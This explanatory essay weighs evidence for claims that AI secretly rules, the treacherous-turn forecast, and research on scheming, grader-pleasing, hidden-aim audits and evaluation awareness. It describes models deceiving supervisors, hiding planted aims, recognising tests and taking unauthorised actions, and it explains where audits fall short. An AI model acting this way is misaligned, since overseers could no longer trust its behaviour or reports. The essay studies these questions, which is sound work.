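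That month somebody also broke into an unclassified CIA system, and it is not clear who. An AI might have done it, but so might any of the foreign intelligence services that regularly attempt such break-ins.

Seven outages in a week could happen by chance. If outages of this size occur independently and average two a week, any particular week has only about a 0.5 percent chance of seven or more, but about one year in five would include such a week. A lower average would make the cluster more surprising. However, the outages were probably not fully independent, because many organisations were installing urgent patches at the same time. Reporters were probably also more likely to cover an outage at a hotel chain once air traffic had stopped.

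A few people went beyond explaining the outages and made a prediction. Anonymous cryptocurrency accounts warned that the world's internet and banks would shut down on 17 November and that people would find their bank accounts empty. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, traces the warning to a test of the US emergency alert system that officials had scheduled for that day. Short videos spread the warning in French and Russian, and a Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes suggested that the cause might be an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the power grid or "an AI takeover".

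The blackout did not happen. This is a good reason to distrust the accounts that predicted it, but it is almost no evidence against hidden AI rule in general, which never implied a blackout on that date. The prediction about empty bank accounts clearly failed too, but the Facebook video had also predicted, more vaguely, "an attack on technology and electronics", and a defender could count the outages at Apple, Marriott and the NSA on 17 November as a partial success.

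### Stating the test in advance

People can avoid such arguments by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. They need to name the version of the claim, the observation, who will make it and by when. They also need to estimate how likely the observation is with and without a hidden AI.

Suppose a believer starts with a credence of 5 percent in the broad version and a doubter starts with 0.1 percent. They agree that, by the end of 2027, auditors will compare the computing power used in ten large data centres with the jobs that staff there can explain. They define a large gap as more than 2 percent of the computing power over a month going unexplained. Both think the auditors would have a 40 percent chance of finding a large gap if the broad version is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false.

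| Result | Likelihood ratio | Believer's new credence | Doubter's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large gap | 8 | 30% | 0.8% |
| No large gap | 0.63 | 3.2% | 0.06% |

The believer and the doubter still disagree after either result, but each knows in advance how much to change their estimate. If three independent tests of this kind all found a large gap, the believer's confidence in the claim would reach about 96 percent and the doubter's about 34 percent.

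The believer should also say in advance which reasons for dismissing contrary evidence would be acceptable. Someone who would dismiss a clean audit because the auditors relied on a particular AI model should object before the audit and ask for other auditors. It helps to write all this down and give a dated copy to someone who doubts the claim, because people easily misremember what they expected.

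Doubters should do the same, since a doubter who cannot name a discovery that would change their mind is also protecting a belief from evidence. The doubter in the example might write that finding an AI's secret instructions in the archives of two rival governments would be 1,000 times more likely if the broad version were true than if it were false. Such a discovery would raise their credence from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent.

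## Whether warnings about future AI deception have the same fault

Some researchers who think it very unlikely that AI already secretly controls events worry that a future AI will behave well until people can no longer stop it. Like people who believe AI is already in control, they think an AI's good behaviour is weak evidence about its aims, and critics have accused them of making a claim that no evidence could refute. This is true of some of their claims, but researchers can test much of what they worry about on existing models.

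### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a hypothetical future in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause less harm as their software improves. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a far more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. The AI behaves so well that the group releases it, and disaster follows. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and suddenly begins to reshape the world to suit its own aims once it is strong enough.

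An AI whose aims people would dislike has a reason to cooperate while they can still switch it off, and an AI with good aims would cooperate anyway. If both are almost certain to pass the sandbox test, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the researchers learn almost nothing from a pass about which kind of AI they have.

The AI need not be deceiving anyone at first. One that aims to make its project's sponsor happy might give helpful answers and earn money until it can put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers shut it down, think they have learned something and trust a successor that has a similar goal. Even a failed test would then fit the theory, which makes this suggestion close to the reasoning behind claims of hidden AI rule.

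John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares Bostrom's argument with one in theology. Some philosophers argue that a good God would not allow pointless suffering, such as that of a deer caught in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so suffering that seems pointless may not be. Similarly, Bostrom holds that an AI that seems safe may not be. Danaher points out that if an AI can hide its intelligence, a dangerous one might already exist, perhaps in Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

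Danaher says this could mean either that the idea of a treacherous turn leads to absurd beliefs and needs revising, or that people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. But he also complains that the debate sets an "absurdly low" standard for taking a merely possible scenario seriously, which suggests asking how probable the scenario is. In 2015 there was no independent reason to think that Watson could plan anything, so the probability that it was hiding a plan was tiny, however well such a plan would have fitted its behaviour.

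### How the forecast differs from hidden AI rule

People who forecast a treacherous turn have no missing evidence to explain. If nobody has yet built an AI able to take over, investigators should find no trace of one, so they don't need to assume that an AI removed the traces.

The AI in Bostrom's argument also stops hiding once it is strong enough to win, whereas the claim that AI secretly rules requires an AI that can steer wars and still keeps hiding. His argument could at most support a suspicion that some AI is waiting, and a waiting AI does not control events. If Bostrom is right, the fact that no AI has openly seized power is some evidence that no AI with that aim is strong enough to succeed yet.

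The forecast includes an explanation of how the deception would arise. Developers can observe what a model does much more easily than why it does it, so training can strengthen good behaviour that a model produces for bad reasons. If this is a real danger, we would expect capable models to be able to tell tests from real use, and some of them to behave differently when they think nobody is checking. Researchers can look for both before any AI is strong enough to take over. If they continued to find neither as models became more capable, a treacherous turn would become less likely.

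People can still make the forecast unfalsifiable by taking every well-behaved model as a further sign of treachery. This would repeat Earl Warren's mistake of treating the absence of sabotage as evidence that it was being planned. A model with good aims is at least as likely to behave well as a treacherous one, so good behaviour isn't evidence of treachery.

### The charge that the warnings are unfalsifiable

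Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse two leading pessimists about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of something close to this. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI trained by anything like current methods will have alien aims and, once it is more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those aims.

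Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about the results of training make testable predictions about the weaker systems that already exist. They do not demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human faults, so they are better evidence that AI picks up human drives than that its drives are alien. They say the book's method is closer to theology than to science.

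Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a friendly chatbot to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of malice, but a weaker reason to trust the chatbot. We think poison is very unlikely because people have been eating their coworkers' cookies for generations, and we have no such experience with machines more capable than ourselves. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that companies keep training chatbots until they say friendly things. If an office had fired everyone who didn't bring cookies, we could infer little about the remaining workers' generosity from the cookies they brought.

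Some defenders of the warnings reply that whether a prediction is risky depends on the rival view. People who forecast powerful AI that acts on its own could have been proved wrong if AI had remained a simple tool, as others expected. But pessimists and optimists who both expect powerful AI, and disagree only about whether it will turn out well, have made few risky predictions against each other. If both sides expected today's chatbots to be friendly, the chatbots' friendliness does not favor either side. Barnett and colleagues, however, say Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly. If that is right, the chatbots' friendliness counts somewhat against the pessimists.

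Unlike the claim that a hidden AI controls everything, which fits any possible observation, the forecast that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone could also be proved wrong, because people could build such an AI and survive. But nobody can safely test this beforehand, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of either outcome. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore weakens the confidence in the book's title more than the worry itself.

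The two sides also disagree about whether people will get a warning. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. Developers could find and correct faults during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on AI too weak to take over must also work the first time it is used on AI strong enough to succeed. Developers can correct only the faults they notice, and a patient AI would hide its aims during the middle period. But for people to get no warning, every such AI would have to be patient, including the clumsy ones. If progress is gradual, it seems likely that some would try to take over too early.

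### What the ape-language studies got wrong

Experiments on existing models are supposed to reveal such early signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that many of these experiments are too weak to show anything either way. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

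A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers who had raised such animals like children collected anecdotes like this and rarely asked how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for other apes. He then recorded and counted everything Nim signed. The videos showed trainers unknowingly prompting the right signs, and Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

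Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in AI research. According to one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of deliberate underperformance, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers told a model to reach a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then reported that it sometimes resisted. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that a model would also waver if given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend, which nobody would consider a threat to humanity.

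They expect the objection that AI, unlike chimpanzees, is improving fast, and they accept that this sometimes justifies publishing rough findings early. They also respond to the objection that an ability to scheme is dangerous even without a tendency to do so. They argue that the danger is smaller without that tendency, since people can tell an obedient model what to do. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models. Their complaint about contrived stories has since lost some force, because agents in their own institute's hacking exercise of July 2026 took unauthorised action against real outsiders. However, the exercise revealed little about the agents' aims.

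*Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a forum post by another sceptic, asks which observations are much more likely if models secretly pursue a lasting goal than if they do not. It finds no good reason to expect larger language models to think about making paperclips while helping with maths homework. To answer the question, researchers need experiments whose results could count for or against such a secret goal.

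### Models that side with their grader

One such experiment concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. When both goals lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell which one a model has learned by watching it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what the models believed.

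The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

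| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Someone who had seen only the late version that believed the grader wanted honesty would have thought it fairly trustworthy. In one transcript the researchers picked out, a late version called its own plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

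The same method worked with preferences as harmless as those in the dessert example. The researchers invented disagreements about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while their choices between those other authorities changed much less. If the gap had stayed the same during training, that would have been evidence against the idea that this kind of training teaches models to please graders.

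Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three models they had each trained to please a known authority. It generally gave the right answer for the model that favoured the grader and the one that favoured OpenAI's leadership, but the model that was supposed to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method. Their explanation is a side assumption of the kind Duhem described, but it has some separate support, because other checks showed that this model had learned its preference least well.

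The study covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks. A model can also please its grader without a long-term plan, so this is far from a treacherous turn. But the study does show that a model can be honest for a reason that disappears when its beliefs change, and Bostrom's argument depends on that possibility.

### Searching for planted aims

Researchers can also plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether teams of colleagues find it, as Anthropic did in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a larger experiment, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

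With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text.

These rates give the probability that an audit finds nothing when there is something to find, which most arguments about hidden AI leave out. Let d be the chance that an audit finds a hidden aim if there is one. If the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 − d. Someone who was 10 percent confident that a model had a hidden aim would be about 6.7 percent confident after a clean audit by chat, and about 4.5 percent confident after a clean audit with the best tool. The assumption of no false alarms is generous to the audit. Every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour and the investigator always made ten guesses, so the results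 don't show how often it would report a hidden aim in a model without one.

Repeating the audit with the same method would mostly find the same things again. Using ordinary chat, the investigator discovered a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the models, it found the deferring habit in 41 runs but the concern for animals in only 37, so it makes sense to combine methods.

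The detection rates may also be too high for stronger models. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80 percent of runs when the models had learned it from documents. The tool helped much less when they had learned it from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared if they had also had the more effective training against confessing. Detection therefore depends on how well a model hides the behaviour, and a more capable model may hide it better than any of these did. Such a model may also have developed its aim in a way that researchers have not thought to reproduce.

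We can include this doubt in the calculation. Let q be the probability that the measured rate carries over to a new model, and suppose that otherwise the audit would find nothing. The probability of a clean audit if there is a hidden aim is then:

P(clean | hidden aim) = 1 − qd

With d at 0.58 and q at 0.5, this is 0.71, and a clean audit lowers the credence only from 10 percent to about 7.3 percent. If q were close to 0, the audit would be nearly worthless. Someone who claims that q is close to 0 should explain what the new model can do that the tested ones could not. Researchers can then train a model to do that and repeat the experiment. No similar experiment can test whether journalists would notice an AI that secretly rules the world, because nobody can plant one.

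### When a model recognises the test

A model that detects that it is being tested can behave well only during the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Within each family of commercial models, the newest scored highest.

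Summerfield and colleagues had already objected to earlier studies of this kind because sorting other conversations is different from noticing that one is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research. A model behaved covertly more often when experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

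Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with good aims always passes a test, while a model with bad aims always passes if it recognises the test and has a 30 percent chance of passing if it doesn't. If models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the probability that a model has bad aims from 10 percent to about 3.2 percent. If they recognise it 80 percent of the time, a model with bad aims passes 86 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 8.7 percent. A pass is weaker evidence of good aims when models can recognise the test, but it is still not evidence of bad aims, and a model with good aims can recognise a test too.

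Failed tests also become harder to interpret. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference openly, some models treated this as a trap, and one sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. This is one reason the researchers used invented documents instead, though they warn that future models may detect that somebody has altered their beliefs.

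Evaluators cannot rely on a model's answers to show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six openly available models differed between test questions and ordinary conversation. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the internal difference hardly predicted which answers would mention a test.

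More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that many of the risks evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't give to models yet. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details are. This problem already affects evaluations. Li and colleagues report that the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Heidari and colleagues describe another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

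## Acting on a small probability, and talking about it

People who run banks, laboratories and governments have to act even when they cannot tell what an AI is doing, whereas an evaluator can decline to give a verdict on a model. Whether a small probability that AI secretly controls events should change their decisions depends on the stakes and on whether any action would help.

### Pascal's mugging

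The usual method is to calculate an action's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If a family's house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, and the loss would be $300,000, the expected loss is $300. The family may sensibly pay that much or a little more for insurance.

The method can go badly wrong when the stakes have no limit. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. Nick Bostrom later retold the story with the French mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim, because Pascal had argued that even a small chance of endless happiness in heaven is worth more than anything on earth. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion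 chance that the threat is real, and the stranger threatens a trillion lives, the expected loss is one life, which is worth far more than five dollars. If the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can name a larger number. A believer in hidden AI rule could similarly argue that the whole future of humanity is at stake, so even a one-in-a-billion chance should outweigh everything else.

Philosophers have not agreed on a reply. One option is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested ignoring anything below 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men do not worry about it. But a person could then divide a danger of 1 in 1,000 into a hundred separate dangers of 1 in 100,000 and ignore them all. Other philosophers limit how much any outcome can count, so the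 stranger cannot win by naming larger numbers. Near the limit, however, saving two trillion lives counts as hardly better than saving one trillion.

Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability of the stranger's story as the number of lives at stake grows, because very few people can ever be in a position where a trillion lives depend on their five dollars. Yudkowsky objected that hardly any evidence could overcome such a penalty, even if the stranger began to work miracles. The stranger might also be secretly testing people and planning to punish those who pay. If the victim has no reason to think one story likelier than the other, the two cancel out.

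### What each version recommends

The illustrative chain of conditions put the broad version at about 1 in 5,600, and people insure against less likely events than that. We therefore can't dismiss it as a mugging just because the number is small. It matters more how much good a response would do if the claim were true. Let p be the credence in the claim, L the harm if it is true, r the share of that harm that a response would prevent, and c the cost of the response. Then:

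expected benefit = p × r × L − c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank sees a 5 percent chance that an AI is acting on its servers without permission. If one is, it would eventually cost the bank $20 million, and a $200,000 audit would prevent 60 percent of that loss. The expected net benefit of the audit is 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 million − $200,000, or $400,000. The audit would be worth its price at any probability above about 1.7 percent. It might also catch a human thief, which is a reason to pay for it even at a lower probability.

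The narrow version also justifies incident reporting, because one organisation may see only a small part of what an AI is doing. The moderator who deleted the strange posts from the German-language wiki took them for spam. An office that collected such reports from many websites might have noticed a pattern. It would have many reports to sort through. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number alone doesn't show how many were serious, so companies would need to agree on what to report and how to grade it.

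The broad version justifies measures that are cheap or useful anyway, such as accounting for AI chips and keeping copies of important public records offline, but not drastic ones. Cutting power to the world's data centres would almost certainly disrupt hospitals and payment systems. To be justified at a credence of 1 in 5,600, a shutdown would have to work and to prevent at least 5,600 times as much harm as it caused. People who act on such suspicions may also choose the wrong target. RAND mentions that false claims linking 5G phone networks to COVID-19 led to attacks on cell towers in the United Kingdom.

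The total version gives a believer almost no guidance on what to do, however high the stakes. An AI that controlled all the evidence would foresee a protest, an audit or a shutdown, and people could not know whether they had hindered it or done what it wanted. Choosing actions with dice might surprise the AI, but it could still respond once it saw what the believer was doing, and the believer would never learn whether the plan had worked. Since any action is as likely to help the AI as to hurt it, the possible effects cancel out, as they do when the mugger might punish people for paying.

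### The theory that people stage the incidents

In the summer of 2026 some writers began to promote a theory nearly opposite to the claim that AI secretly controls events. They claim that AI is not acting on its own, and that companies or governments stage "rogue AI" incidents to sell products or justify regulation.

Health Impact News' *Are you ready for the rogue AI psy-op* (2026) claims that reports of escaped agents are advertisements, like a carmaker "admitting" that its cars use less fuel than planned, and that the scare is a pretext for controlling the public. In September, Natural News' *The AI Doom PSYOP Has Already Failed* (2026) declared the operation a failure and speculated about what the plotters might try next. Two months later, the same site's *There's No Such Thing as Rogue AI* (2026) called the story a weapon against open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run).

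On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, President Donald Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that made only China happy. Benjamin Dow, in The Skeptic, cites these remarks as conspiratorial language that dismisses a serious question, since Trump gave no evidence of a plot. Trump could have argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States without accusing anybody of conspiring.

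The accusers disagree about the motive. In the most popular story, large companies want regulation because it would shut out their rivals. But Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. If he is right about the effect of the rules, the companies have no financial reason to stage incidents to get them.

The staging theory is a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense because it involves human plotters, so Keeley's question of how many sources a believer has to distrust applies to it. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, reads the order of the summer's announcements as a sign of an organised publicity campaign. But in Hussain's own chronology, Hugging Face, the victim, announced the July attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. If OpenAI planned the sequence, Hugging Face was either part of the plan or unknowingly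 followed it.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) raises two points that a believer would also have to explain. METR, an outside investigator, took no payment for its inquiry into the attack, and OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for months without disclosing it. A company that wanted such incidents as advertising would have had little reason to keep one quiet. The believer could answer that the delay made the story more dramatic, but then both publicity and silence would count as signs of a campaign.

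The objection that somebody would have talked applies here but is still weak. If 200 people knew that the July attack was staged, Grimes's formula gives only about a 2 percent chance of a leak within five months, even at the high rate from the FBI laboratory case. Believers and critics will learn more from documents, such as the instructions people gave the agents.

The companies' warnings also seem to have hurt them financially. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI was delaying its first public share sale. ABC News reports that shares slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, at the prospect of slower data centre construction. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that the warnings were meant to attract investors, because a company can have several reasons to delay a share sale and might accept a short-term loss to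 keep rivals out.

Health Impact News made a "soft prediction" that a "rogue AI" false flag, an attack staged so that others get the blame, would cause deaths or massive financial losses before the end of 2026. The date makes this easier to check than James Cameron's suspicion. But people who think AI is really escaping control also expect serious incidents, so a disaster in December would not show that anyone had staged it. The November outages are a poor match, because the government said it saw no sign that they were deliberate, and plotters who wanted to frame AI would have needed it to call them deliberate. The article also claims that any new rules will really be about controlling people, before anyone knows what the rules are, so no actual law could count against this claim.

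### Suspecting exaggeration

It is much more reasonable to suspect that companies exaggerate. A company can use a real incident as advertising, and it can sincerely fear its products while hoping that regulation will hurt its competitors. Dow accepts that people may reasonably suspect AI companies of withholding information or serving their own interests. He thinks the problem starts when people refuse to consider any explanation other than a secret plot.

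Several critics of the industry make claims of this more modest kind. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, uses the word "psyops" but mainly accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of building on an old myth about hidden beings inside machines. Hussain also reports a *New York Post* investigation in which industry insiders claimed that the two companies had oversold the incidents. Abhi Kumar, who co-founded a voice AI company, thinks the July attack looked like a failure to secure a test environment. All of these claims could be true even if nobody faked an attack, and readers can check each company's description against reports from the victims and outside investigators.

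In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputes the idea that companies invented the fear of AI to make money. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He also links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, debated the danger with Yudkowsky and others. Some people have been willing to give up a lot of money to issue such warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

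This is strong evidence that the fear is older than the companies and that many people share it without profiting from it, but not that the companies describe every incident fairly. Alexander considers the stories about corporate motives "clearly false", which is too strong if the claim is only that companies also use the danger to make their products look powerful. Amodei's sincerity in 2013 is weak evidence about how a publicity department worded a statement in 2026.

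### Two ways to do harm

Repeating an unsupported accusation can harm innocent people. If the accusation spreads, it can also make the public distrust the auditors and reporters who would have to expose a real case. A claim that AI already rules may persuade people that it is too late to act, as the writer concluded in the DeepLearning.AI post.

Dismissing a warning as a conspiracy theory may do harm by stopping an investigation that would have found something. People could have dismissed early suspicions about Watergate this way, and a company could now use the label against people who ask what its AI agents did. OpenAI's agents did coordinate through a public wiki for weeks, and anyone who had reported this in June might have sounded foolish.

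People can reduce both dangers by requiring less evidence to check a claim than to repeat it as fact. If spreading a true accusation does as much good as spreading a false one does harm, a person should spread an accusation only if they think it more likely true than false. If the burden of a reliable check is only a fiftieth of the benefit of exposing a real case, the check is worth making for anyone more than 2 percent confident in the claim. A bank clerk who is 5 percent confident that an AI sent a strange payment should therefore tell the auditors but should not announce online that an AI runs the bank.

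### Whether facts change believers' minds

Dow thinks people adopt conspiracy theories partly to make sense of uncertainty, to feel secure and in control, and to belong to a group. He thinks AI triggers all three needs, and he urges people to respond before such beliefs become established and harder to change. Experiments suggest that evidence often has a substantial effect on these beliefs. If they mainly met psychological needs, one might expect it to have little effect, even early on.

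In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model then argued against those reasons in a short written conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The conversations did not reduce belief in real conspiracies.

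To find out why this works, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment and removed possible causes one at a time. In the first of two studies, 1,290 people rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. These were the results of five of its eight conditions:

| Condition | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| The AI argued with evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
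| The AI gave relevant facts without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last condition differed clearly from the first. An AI that could not use evidence told stories and appealed to emotion instead, for example by asking people to think of the victims of 9/11, and this was much less effective. The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six or seven points between the other conditions. The researchers also removed facts, sources and logical arguments together, so they cannot tell which of these mattered most.

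In the second study, with 903 people, a conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for one about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. A single message that answered the person's own reasons had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. Beliefs that people called very important to their worldview also weakened, though perhaps by less.

Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Average belief in the second study fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and only 23 percent of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. The participants volunteered for online surveys and may not include the most committed believers. Even so, the results support the particularists' doubts that believers generally ignore evidence.

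This suggests that someone trying to talk a friend out of believing in hidden AI rule should ask which version the friend believes and why, then answer those reasons. If the friend cites Fulford's bank computers, they can discuss payments and audits. RAND's commentary recommends a broader message, that AI widens access to information and that algorithms merely reflect their users. That seems riskier, because companies do choose what their algorithms promote, and a believer who notices this will have a new reason for distrust.

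### When the one arguing is an AI

An AI is not well suited to persuading someone that AI does not rule the world. A chatbot's denial or confession would be almost no evidence either way, and the believer might even take a persuasive answer as a demonstration of AI's power over human minds.

The method seems to work even on people who generally distrust AI. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that those with low trust in AI still changed their belief by about 10.7 points more than similar people in the control groups. But they measured trust by asking whether people trusted new technologies like ChatGPT, and someone can distrust a chatbot without thinking that it belongs to a secret government. They also cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that belief fell by a similar amount when people thought they were talking to a human expert. A human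 could therefore have the conversation instead, if they could find equally relevant facts.

The believer's suspicion of a persuasive AI has some basis. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory, and it could change average belief substantially in either direction. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it promoted conspiracies than when it argued against them. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction could reverse the increase in belief. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

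Someone talking to a believer can use an AI to find facts without asking the believer to trust it. They could check each fact in a source the believer already accepts, such as a printed bank statement or a book from before 2020, and leave out any they cannot confirm. They should also say that an AI helped. Checking facts this way will not help with a believer in the total version, who could reject the bank statement and the book as well.
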